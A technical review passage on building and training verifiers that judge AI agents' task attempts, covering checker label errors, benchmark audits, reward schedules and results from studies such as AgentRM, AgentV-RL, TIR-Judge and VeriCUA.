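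In Lv and colleagues' audit, experts judged 117 of the 160 attempts successful. The checkers rejected 17 of those (15%) and accepted 11 of the 43 failures (26%). They agreed with the experts on 82.5% of attempts, compared with 73% if they had accepted everything, and Cohen's kappa comes to about 0.57. A larger share of the generated checkers, 94.5%, were executable, so a checker that runs can still give wrong verdicts.

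The 82.5% figure understates how serious the errors are for training a verifier. The checkers labelled 49 attempts as failures, but 17 of these, more than a third, were successes. Using those 17 as examples of failure would teach the verifier to reject good work. The proportion would be lower for an agent that fails more often, since it would produce more genuine failures and fewer successes to mislabel. Ten attempts per application are too few to show which applications are worst, although the checkers wrongly rejected four of the ten attempts at operating-system tasks.

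### Can a model write a checker for someone else's task?

Yin and colleagues tested checker writing in isolation. A model receives a task's instruction and environment, but no solution, and writes a program that returns pass or fail. They run the program on hidden test cases. Their benchmark has 222 tasks covering calls to software tools, changes to an application's state, and fixes to code. The 4,993 test cases include the reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants of them, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

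The score, normalised balanced accuracy, is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Checkers from GPT-6-astra, the best model, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The gap was widest for tasks that depend on the resulting state of an application, which are the most like computer use. On those tasks, the checkers accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions.

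Most of these wrong rejections come from checkers that reject everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything, and they caused 93% to 96% of the wrong rejections. In one shopping task, the checker had to find three office items in an order, but its list of keywords omitted headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. The models tested their checkers, but some tried only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions, and others never got a correct solution to pass.

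One known success is enough to catch a checker that rejects everything, which is a strong argument for the trial runs in VeriGen and the reference results in WorkRover. The figures from the separate runs imply that GPT-6-astra's other checkers wrongly rejected only 2% to 4% of valid solutions. But checkers that reject everything also reject every invalid solution, which lowers the average share of invalid solutions accepted. If the main results contain a similar share of these checkers, the remaining ones accept about 8% of invalid solutions, rather than the average of 5%. After filtering, accepting invalid solutions would then be a larger problem than rejecting valid ones. Lv and colleagues' audit of filtered tasks supports this, though it is based on only 43 failures.

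More reasoning barely changed GPT-6-astra's overall score. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common harness and 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code. All four GPT models scored lower in OpenAI's Codex than in the common harness. Yin and colleagues note that reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, so the harness may not explain the whole change.

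Veritas is a harness for this job. It gives the model an exact description of the evidence the checker will have when it runs, so the model can't rely on anything it sees only while writing. It also provides a searchable library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated, such as getting a customer's confirmation before a refund, and nine principles for writing checkers, such as judging outcomes rather than methods and making each test as loose as possible while still catching errors. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared Veritas with seven general-purpose harnesses, all running GLM-5.2. The table gives Cohen's kappa against the benchmarks' official verdicts, counting a missing verdict as an error.

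| Benchmark | Seven general harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The last two rows are the fairest test, because the researchers designed Veritas using tasks from the first two benchmarks. Agreement of 0.47 and 0.55 is a clear improvement, but too low for a developer to treat the labels as the truth. Most of the general harnesses' shortfall came from failing to produce a working checker. When they did produce one, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, as in VerifierBench.

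### Errors in checkers that people wrote

Developers could avoid generated checkers by taking tasks from established benchmarks, as Wang, Lu and colleagues did when they trained VeriCUA on labels from OSWorld. Benchmark labels also contain errors. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe two audits of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with tests. In the first, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review, but the later audit found that 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

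When Yin and colleagues assembled VerifierBench, they dropped 45 of their 267 original tasks because the official checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 cases, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

Checkers for web and desktop tasks also reject successful attempts. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results for the rule-based checkers in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web attempts with human verdicts. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the attempts that people considered successful. That is about three times the rate in Lv and colleagues' audit of generated checkers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

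Wan and colleagues also ran a judge based on OpenAI's Codex on about 1,000 attempts from another benchmark, OmniGUIRewardBench. The Codex judge disagreed with the rule-based verdict on 71 attempts. People reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the Codex judge more often than with the rules. If they reached a clear verdict every time, the rules were wrong on at least 36 attempts, or about 3.6% of the total. The true figure could be higher, because nobody rechecked the attempts on which the Codex judge and the rules agreed.

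The effect is larger on OSWorld. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 tasks, the VAGEN verifier built by Cui and colleagues agreed with human labels nearly ten percentage points more often than with OSWorld's checkers. About 35 fewer of its verdicts therefore counted as mistakes when judged against the human labels.

### What wrong labels do to a verifier's score

These errors matter when comparing verifiers. In a hypothetical example, agents make 1,000 attempts and 500 succeed. The checker rejects 75 of the successes (15%) and makes no other mistakes. A developer uses its verdicts to score three verifiers.

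| Verifier | Agreement with the checker | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 92.5% | 100% |
| Copies the checker exactly | 100% | 92.5% |
| Copies the checker, plus 50 mistakes of its own | 95% | 87.5% |

The perfect verifier has the lowest agreement. The third verifier has the lowest true accuracy, but its agreement is 2.5 points higher than the perfect verifier's, so a developer who chose between the two by agreement would pick the less accurate one.

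How many of the checker's errors a trained verifier could learn depends on the kind of error. If the errors were random, such as occasional crashes, the verifier couldn't predict them on new attempts, and they would mostly add noise. But a program applies the same rule every time. If it rejects every file in a valid but unexpected format, a verifier trained on its labels can learn to do the same. When that verifier and a prompted one without this training are scored against the same checker, or another that makes the same errors, the trained verifier has an advantage, and part of its lead may come from having learned those errors. Human labels on the attempts where the two verifiers and the checker disagree would show how much.

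## Turning labelled attempts into a trained verifier

The label on an attempt records whether the agent succeeded, but not which step went wrong or which check would have exposed the failure. Whether a developer needs that information depends on the kind of verifier they want to train.

### The forms a dedicated verifier can take

To build the simplest kind of verifier, a developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a score r between 0 and 1, then trains it on labelled attempts. The usual loss is −log r for a success and −log(1 − r) for a failure, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a failed attempt, the loss is about 4.6 if the model scores it 0.99 and 0.9 if the model scores it 0.6. This method needs only the labels, but the model cannot reason in writing before it gives a score.

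Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from school mathematics. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. One solution took 20% off the price of a single service and gave a total of $8 for both. A verifier that outputs a number scored this solution 0.999. Another verifier, which wrote out its reasoning, calculated $16 and rejected the solution.

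A model that generates text can also answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. Training it this way takes the same data as training a scoring model, but training it to reason first also requires verification traces. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues warn that many traces are still poor after a developer filters them by verdict, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model finds the decisive evidence in 40% of its traces and guesses in the other 60%. The filter keeps 70% of the traces, and three in seven of those are lucky guesses. To improve the traces, they show the model a correct solution while it writes each one, then leave that solution out of the training example. For an agent's work, a successful attempt at the same task might serve the same purpose.

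Some uses need a score for every step, such as telling an agent in training which of its actions helped. The direct way to label a step is to let the agent continue from it several times and count the successes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, calculate that ten steps with eight continuations each take 80 runs per problem, and put the compute at 38.8 times that of training a model on outcomes alone.

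They derive step scores from outcome labels instead. The score of a whole attempt y is

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training would produce y, π_ref(y) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises this score for successes and lowers it for failures. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and each step contributes β log [π_θ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]. That contribution is the step's score.

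Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t equals β log E[exp(r/β)], where r is the final score and the expectation is over the reference model's possible continuations. The total therefore lies between the average final score and the best one. This result holds for any pair of models, because it only requires probabilities to add up to one. It makes the step scores consistent with the model's score for the whole attempt, but that score may be wrong.

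*FreePRM* (2025) uses a cruder method. It labels every step of a correct solution as correct and every step of an incorrect one as incorrect, then adjusts the training to compensate for some of the wrong labels. If an agent failed a task because of one bad click among forty sensible ones, forty of the labels would be wrong.

The most elaborate verifiers call tools before they decide. Their training traces have to include the calls and results, and RL also requires a way to execute each new call. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), a system for detecting misinformation in text and images, avoids live calls during RL by using stored results from a teacher model's earlier tool calls.

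### Scores for agents: AgentRM

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared a prompted verifier with scoring models trained in two ways. They used three text-based environments for training: shopping on a website (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). They first fine-tuned a small agent on about 3,100 expert attempts so that it could explore competently. They then ran this agent on about 12,000 other tasks and trained the scoring models on its attempts and the outcomes provided by the environments.

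The explicit version uses a search tree for each task. The agent proposes up to five next actions from a promising state and plays each one out to the end. The results pass back up the tree to update the value of every earlier state. After 40 rounds, each state has an estimated value V(s), and the training data excludes states with fewer than three visits. A model then learns to predict the values by minimising the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (V̂(s_t) − V(s_t))².

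The implicit version follows Yuan and colleagues. The agent makes 16 complete attempts per task, and the model learns only from their final results. The prompted version is an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, which reads five attempts and picks one.

The test used nine sets of tasks, six of which were not used in training. An ordinary Llama-3-8B agent made five attempts at each task, and each verifier chose one of those attempts. The table gives the average score, which for most tasks is the percentage of the task completed. The first column of scores is for a single attempt in which the agent always takes its most probable action.

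| Tasks | Single attempt | Prompted | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (in training) | 57.8 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (in training) | 51.1 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| SciWorld (in training) | 48.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (following instructions) | 52.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
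| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up data) | 76.1 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (changing data) | 41.6 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 43.9 |
| **Overall** | 52.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

The explicit model was clearly the best, with a gain of 8.8 points over the single attempt. Weighted by the number of test tasks, the gain was about 10 points on the six unfamiliar sets and 8 on the three familiar ones. The model also worked on attempts by an agent that was not in its training data, raising the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent from 62.4 to 74.9. This is encouraging for using small verifiers to judge larger agents.

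On PDDL, though, choosing among five attempts gave a lower score than a single attempt, whichever verifier chose, probably because the five attempts involve random sampling and are worse on average. A random choice among the five would have been a better baseline than the single attempt, but the study doesn't include one. The comparison between verifiers doesn't have this problem, but the prompted verifier was a small model that did badly, and a stronger model might have done much better.

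It is also unclear how much checking the explicit model does. By default its input leaves out the result of the agent's last action, and adding that result raised the overall score only from 61.5 to 62.0. Removing the agent's reasoning and observations, leaving only its actions, lowered the score to 58.3. The model seems to have learned mostly which sequences of actions tend to succeed. That is useful for ranking attempts, but a verifier that relies on it could easily accept a failed attempt that contains the usual actions. The best-of-five test wouldn't reveal this, because the verifier never has to reject all five.

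In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues found the reverse: their implicit model chose better solutions than one trained on sampled step labels, and it took much less compute. Xia and colleagues trained their implicit model with a different loss, and on partial scores instead of right-or-wrong labels, so the disagreement may come from the training details as much as from the subject. Until a study varies these factors one at a time, a developer can't assume that the implicit method will work for agents.

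### Writing traces and filtering them: AgentV-RL

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that reasons over several turns and runs Python code. They built and tested it mainly on mathematics, where a solution can be judged by comparing its final answer with the known one.

The verifier examines each solution twice. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the previous one. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem, which can catch a solution that reads well but ignores a constraint. In both directions, the model first plans its checks, then carries them out with up to three calls to Python, and finally reviews its findings and answers true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is the score for that direction, and the system averages the two scores.

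In one problem about choosing three numbers between 1 and 100, the solution used 5,884 for the number of ways to pick 3 items from 34. A verifier that only reasoned in text repeated the error and accepted the solution. The new verifier ran the calculation, got 5,984 and rejected the solution.

To make the training data, Zhang, Fu and colleagues took questions with known answers from public collections and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each. They kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect solutions. A language model then wrote forward and backward verification traces, and they discarded those whose verdict didn't match the known answer.

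They used 15,000 of these traces for SFT. A trace H is a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, where the observations are the outputs of the Python code. The loss is

L = −E [ Σ_i 1(τ_i ≠ o_i) · log π_θ(τ_i | H_<i) ],

where τ_i is the i-th element of the trace and the indicator 1(τ_i ≠ o_i) is 0 for observations and 1 for everything else. The model reads the tool outputs, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Without this mask, it would practise writing plausible results itself, which is a bad habit in a verifier.

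The filter relies entirely on the labels being correct. Labels based on mathematical answers are mostly reliable, but generated checkers for desktop tasks can label many successes as failures, as Lv and colleagues found in their audit. The filter would then discard every trace that correctly recognised one of those successes and keep any that reported a fault that wasn't there.

### Learning from groups of verdicts

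In the RL stage, the model writes its own traces on another 50,000 samples, making eight attempts to verify each solution. Each attempt gets a reward of +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

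where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The rewards add up to 6 − 2 = 4, so the mean is 0.5. The six right attempts are 0.5 above the mean and the two wrong ones are 1.5 below it, which gives a variance of (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25)/8 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.866. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.5/0.866 = 0.577, and each wrong one gets −1.5/0.866 = −1.732. The two mistakes together carry as much weight as the six correct verdicts. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so the rarer result always has the stronger effect per attempt. (Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages.)

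The full objective adds two safeguards:

J = E [ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|H_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i) − β D_KL } ].

G is the size of the group, |H_i| is the length of attempt i, and t runs over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes. The ratio ρ_it is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the term D_KL penalises drifting from a reference model. Tool outputs again don't count towards the objective.

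If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which would make the advantage 0/0. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives a common version of the formula that adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage exactly 0. Such a group contains no information about which way of checking works better. Zhang, Fu and colleagues remove these groups from training.

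This is a serious limitation for a lenient verifier. If it wrongly accepts a near-miss in all eight of its sampled verdicts, the rewards are identical and it learns nothing through RL from the kind of example it most needs to learn from. Getting a first correct verdict then requires another step, such as SFT on a trace that catches the fault or sampling more verdicts per group.

Wrong labels do the most harm when the verifier's attempts disagree. Suppose the label in the worked example is wrong, so the six attempts that agree with it are mistaken. Training then penalises each of the two correct verdicts three times as strongly as it reinforces each of the six mistakes. If all eight attempts had contradicted the wrong label, the group would have had no effect on training.

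The +1 or −1 reward also doesn't depend on how the verifier reached its verdict, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful check. *MM-VeriAgent* adds a reward for evidence: the number of items in both the verifier's cited evidence and a reference list, divided by the number in either. If the verifier cites three items and two of them are in a reference list of three, it scores 2/4 = 0.5. Someone has to prepare the reference lists separately, because outcome labels don't include them.

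### How much the training helped

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and each verifier chose one. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (scores whole solutions) | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scores whole solutions) | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
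| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scores steps) | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after AgentV-RL | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of 25.2 points is over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Skywork learned to score responses by general preference, so the fairer baseline is the paper's own 4-billion-parameter model before training. That model scored 72.4 on MATH500, and training added 6.6 points, or 33 problems. On AIME24, training added 16.6 points, but that is only five of 30 problems. The scorer of individual steps still did better on GSM8K, the easiest set.

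Training accounts for only part of the 6.6 points. The untrained model checked each solution once, without tools, and wrote about 2,600 tokens, while the trained one followed the two-way procedure with Python and wrote about 8,300. Zhang, Fu and colleagues ran the procedure on the untrained model too. This alone added up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, and SFT and then RL brought further gains. With training but no Python, the verifier scored 77.4 on MATH500, so the tool accounts for 1.6 points.

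The split is harder to determine because the paper lists the same 79.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model in a separate comparison of model sizes, which it describes as using no training. That description is probably a mistake, since the comparison of training stages shows a gain at each stage.

The starting model mattered more than the training. The same recipe raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.2 to 60.6 on MATH500, a much larger gain, but the model still scored well below the untrained Qwen model with half as many parameters. A developer with a weak verifier should probably try a better base model before building a training pipeline.

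A small test outside mathematics measured the accuracy of the trained verifier's verdicts. On solutions to programming problems, it reached 70.9%, compared with 57.1% for the untrained model. On 150 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the verifier, using web search, reached 66%, compared with 40% for the untrained model. Another untrained model, with 24 billion parameters, reached 63% on those questions. These results are promising, but a program or a written answer is a short text that contains most of what the verifier has to judge, whereas an agent's trajectory can omit the decisive evidence.

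### Training without a teacher

The traces for SFT often come from a larger commercial model, the teacher. The developer has to pay to use it, and the student may inherit its mistakes. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the teacher is necessary. Its system, TIR-Judge, can run Python code while judging answers to prompts.

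Both versions learned from about 26,000 examples in which one answer was known to be better than another. People supplied some of these preferences. For others, open models wrote the answers, and a program or a comparison with a known solution determined which was better. In the version with a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote traces, the researchers kept about 10,000 that reached the right verdict, and the student went through SFT and then RL.

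The version without a teacher starts with RL on the original model. The resulting model writes four traces per prompt, and the researchers keep only those with a correct verdict, the required format and no code errors. They select one trace per prompt, preferring short traces with few tool calls, then fine-tune the original model on the selected traces and run RL again. They repeat this cycle so that each round of RL starts from a model fine-tuned on better traces. Filtering and SFT without RL brought only modest gains.

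The reward also covers the use of tools. A correct verdict earns 1 if the format is right, the code runs without errors and the model makes no more than three tool calls, and 0.1 if any of these conditions isn't met. A wrong verdict earns 0. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the model gets the full reward only if it doesn't use tools, which discourages unnecessary calls.

The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following questions. The model scores two answers separately and is counted as right if the better one gets the higher score.

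| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Untrained, with Python | 59.1% | 56.7% |
| Trained with a teacher | 65.9% | 71.0% |
| Trained without a teacher | 69.8% | 70.3% |

Access to Python hurt the models' performance before training but helped it afterwards. In one example, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. An untrained model counted by reading, found 23 in one letter and 20 in the other, and then preferred the second, claiming it had more. The trained model wrote a few lines of code, counted 58 and 60, and also found that the second letter wasn't all in capitals.

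The teacher made no consistent difference. When the models scored answers separately, the smaller one did better without a teacher on all six benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' comparison, while the larger one did better with a teacher on five of the six. A small verifier can therefore learn to use a tool well from outcome rewards alone, at least when the tool is Python and the material is text.

Training without a teacher still required labels, since both versions relied on the same 26,000 known preferences. The original model must also reach some correct verdicts by itself, or every group in the first round of RL would contain only wrong ones. A small model that can write Python may meet that condition for mathematics but be unable to navigate an unfamiliar desktop application. Group-based RL also needs several attempts at verifying the same state, but the desktop state an agent leaves behind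 generally allows only one, a problem that did not arise for AgentV-RL or TIR-Judge.

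## A controlled comparison of trained and prompted verifiers

In October 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues published VeriCUA, a verifier that learns from a single verification attempt on each desktop state. Their study is also a controlled test of training. They built one verification system and kept its prompts, tools and step limits the same while changing the model in charge. Models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each took that role before and after training, and two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, took it without training. (In the same month, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) released a purely prompted system under the same name, in *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents*.)

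### The Judge and the Probe

In VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues train a model called the Judge to choose checks and decide when to stop, while an unchanged model called the Probe operates the computer. Within each benchmark, every Judge is paired with the same Probe, so any difference in results between two Judges must come from their decisions.

The Judge starts with the task, a list of the agent's actions, and the most recent screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure, even if others are unresolved. Otherwise, the Judge passes the unresolved checks to the Probe.

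The Probe can click, type, press keys, scroll and wait for up to 15 steps. It sends back a new status for each check it has settled, usually with a screenshot, and the Judge applies the same rule again. The system allows at most two rounds of probing. The Judge is instructed to accept the Probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, so a mistake by the Probe can cause a wrong verdict.

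The Judge's first call matters most because the Judge can't reword its checks afterwards. On desktops, the Probe receives only the checks, not the original task. In one case, the Judge had to determine whether a feature called Presenter Console was off. The trained Judge's check named the menu that holds the setting, and the Probe inspected it in two steps. When a check left out the location, the Probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting.

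The Probe has no shell and can't read files directly, unlike VAGEN, the prompted verifier by Cui and colleagues. This probably limits both trained and untrained Judges. Sun and colleagues' prompted verifier reached a verdict on 45% of attempts when it could see only an Android device's screen, and on 82% when it could also read the device's files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failures in both cases.

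### One attempt per end state

Wang and colleagues make one verification attempt per end state because the state is hard to restore for a second. This rules out the group-based RL used for AgentV-RL. An agent in training can try the same task eight times because the software resets the desktop to the same starting state, but a verifier has to start from whatever the agent left behind. The first verification attempt changes that state, since the Probe opens menus and switches windows, and running the agent again may produce a different one. Two desktops can also look identical in screenshots but differ in other ways, such as whether an edit is saved.

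The constraint is practical rather than absolute. OSWorld runs on virtual machines, and Xie and colleagues explain that a snapshot stores the computer's complete state. They chose not to keep one for every task because each would take up gigabytes. A developer training a verifier could delete each snapshot after a few verdicts, so the time needed to save and restore it may matter more than the space. Sun and colleagues restore an end state on an Android emulator in about 15 seconds and run several verification passes on it.

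Faster tools are also appearing. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that can copy a running session, including its memory and files, into many parallel sessions. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes similar live copying because relaunching a program from saved files takes agents a lot of time and memory. With such tools, a developer could train a desktop verifier on groups of verdicts about the same state. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it isn't known how much accuracy they lose by using a single attempt.

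Their own tests recreate end states by replaying each recorded attempt from a clean start, with a separate replay for every verifier run. To make this fair, they keep an attempt only if six replays all lead to the same outcome and nearly identical final screenshots. The filter is sensible, but it removes unstable attempts, which a verifier would also have to judge in ordinary use.

### The reward schedule

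The training algorithm has only one verdict per state, so it can't determine whether attempts that used the Probe did better than those that didn't. Wang and colleagues therefore put this information into the reward.

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how sure the Judge should be before it stops. If it has a probability q of being right from the screenshots alone, stopping earns an average of 1.0q − 0.7(1 − q), or 1.7q − 0.7. Probing would earn 0.7 if it made the Judge certain to be right, so stopping is better whenever q is above 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. The schedule therefore makes it better on average to accept up to an 18% chance of error than to make a check that would remove it. If probing made the Judge right only 90% of the time, the threshold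 would be about 76%.

The schedule penalizes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, so it does nothing specific to discourage leniency. It also scores any guess above an unresolved verdict. Sun and colleagues let their verifier abstain. On OSWorld, it gave a verdict on 78% of attempts and agreed with the checkers on 88.7% of those, compared with 79.5% when abstentions counted as rejections. Abstaining is useful when a developer is filtering training data and can discard some attempts.

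To turn rewards into training signals, Wang and colleagues use a method from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*. It compares each verdict with all the others in the batch, which concern different tasks and different end states:

A_i = (r_i − μ_B) / √(σ_B² + ε),

where r_i is the reward for verdict i, μ_B and σ_B² are the mean and variance of the rewards in the batch, and ε is a small constant. Every word the Judge wrote on the way to the verdict gets the same advantage A_i. The Probe's outputs don't count.

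If the Judge gets seven of ten verdicts in a batch right, two of them after probing, and three wrong, one of them after probing, the mean reward is 0.47 and the standard deviation is about 0.70. A correct verdict then gets an advantage of 0.76 without probing and 0.33 with it. A wrong verdict gets −1.68 without probing and −1.11 with it.

Unlike comparing verdicts within a group, this lets the Judge learn from a mistake it makes every time. If it always accepts the same near-miss, it would learn nothing from a group of identical rewards, but in a mixed batch each of those mistakes falls below the mean and is penalized. The drawback is that some end states are much easier than others, so a correct verdict on an obvious failure gets a positive advantage even if any model would have got it right.

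Hu and colleagues found that the single-attempt version did about as well as GRPO at training a general chat model, scoring 46.7 to GRPO's 46.8 on a standard test. For complex work with tools, they recommend a version that samples several attempts and first subtracts the group's average reward. It averaged 24.1% on mathematics with Python, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues' task looks more like complex tool use than general chat, but they can't use that version because of the single-attempt constraint.

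### Human tasks and machine-made traces

Training had two stages. For SFT, Kimi-K2.6 wrote verification traces for attempts by four agents, and Wang and colleagues kept about 1,270 traces whose verdict matched the outcome. For RL, the Judge verified new attempts by the same four agents on 280 OSWorld tasks. The labels in both stages came from OSWorld's executable checkers.

People made those tasks and checkers. Xie and colleagues collected ideas from tutorials, forums, videos and courses, adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks, and had each task tested by two authors who hadn't prepared it. VeriCUA therefore tests data synthesis, because models produced the attempts and the verification traces, but not task synthesis. Testing task synthesis would require training the same Judge on machine-generated tasks, such as those from VeriGen, and comparing the results.

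The 280 training tasks may also overlap with the OSWorld test. Wang and colleagues tested the Judge on 414 attempts at OSWorld tasks that need neither a network connection nor Google Drive. OSWorld has a limited number of such tasks. When *ENVS* (2026), a study of training methods for desktop agents, excluded tasks that depended on the network or didn't reset reliably, 300 of 368 remained. Unless the 414 attempts came from the few tasks not used in training, the Judge had already practised on most of the tasks in its OSWorld test, though not on the same attempts.

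### Agreement with the checkers

The table shows how often each Judge's verdict matched the checker's, averaged over four runs per attempt. Each test uses 100 attempts, either at phone tasks from MobileWorld or at web tasks from WebArena-Verified. The Judge was not trained on either set.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
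| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| 2B model, prompted | 66.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 62.2% |
| 2B model, trained | 77.8% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 70.8% |
| 1B model, prompted | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| 1B model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Training helped every model on every benchmark, and even the trained 1-billion-parameter model had a higher average than GPT-5.4. Since the prompts, Probe and limits were the same, the differences within each pair must come from training or chance.

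Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy for checking matters more than model size, because the prompted models, from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, all average between 68% and 70%. But the models differ widely on individual benchmarks. GPT-5.4 is eight points better than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on OSWorld and more than nine points worse on MobileWorld. The trained model leads GPT-5.4 on OSWorld by only 0.12 points, or two verdicts out of 1,656. Training usefully brought a small model level with a far larger one on familiar tasks, but didn't make it meaningfully more accurate than the larger model.

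Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that a stronger model helps. They had several models judge human-labelled recordings in a single call. On the hard cases, accuracy rose from 57.0% with Gemini 3 Flash to 69.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. On the full set, where most cases are easier, it rose only from 87.0% to 89.7%.

The prompted Judges might have done better with other prompts. Wang and colleagues tried adding two worked examples, which changed the averages of GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 by about a point at most. But the examples only showed how to write checks for a task, not how to read evidence or when to stop. Knowing when to stop is half of what the trained Judge is supposed to have learned. The Judge also writes its checks after seeing the attempt. Rosset and colleagues avoid this order because it encourages criteria that suit whatever the agent did. The comparison with VAGEN is weaker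 still, because Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN on the 4-billion-parameter model, where it scored 65.3% on OSWorld. Cui and colleagues had run it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured 83% to 85% against OSWorld's checkers, though on different attempts.

### How far the training transfers

For the 4-billion-parameter Judge, the gain was 8.27 points on OSWorld, 4.00 on MobileWorld and 1.25 on WebArena-Verified. The WebArena-Verified gain is five verdicts out of 400, from four runs on each of 100 attempts. With 100 attempts, a score of about 63% has a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 5 to 10 points, depending on how often the four runs on an attempt agree. Comparing two Judges on the same attempts removes some of that uncertainty, but probably not enough to make 1.25 points meaningful. The MobileWorld gain is 16 verdicts, which is suggestive at best.

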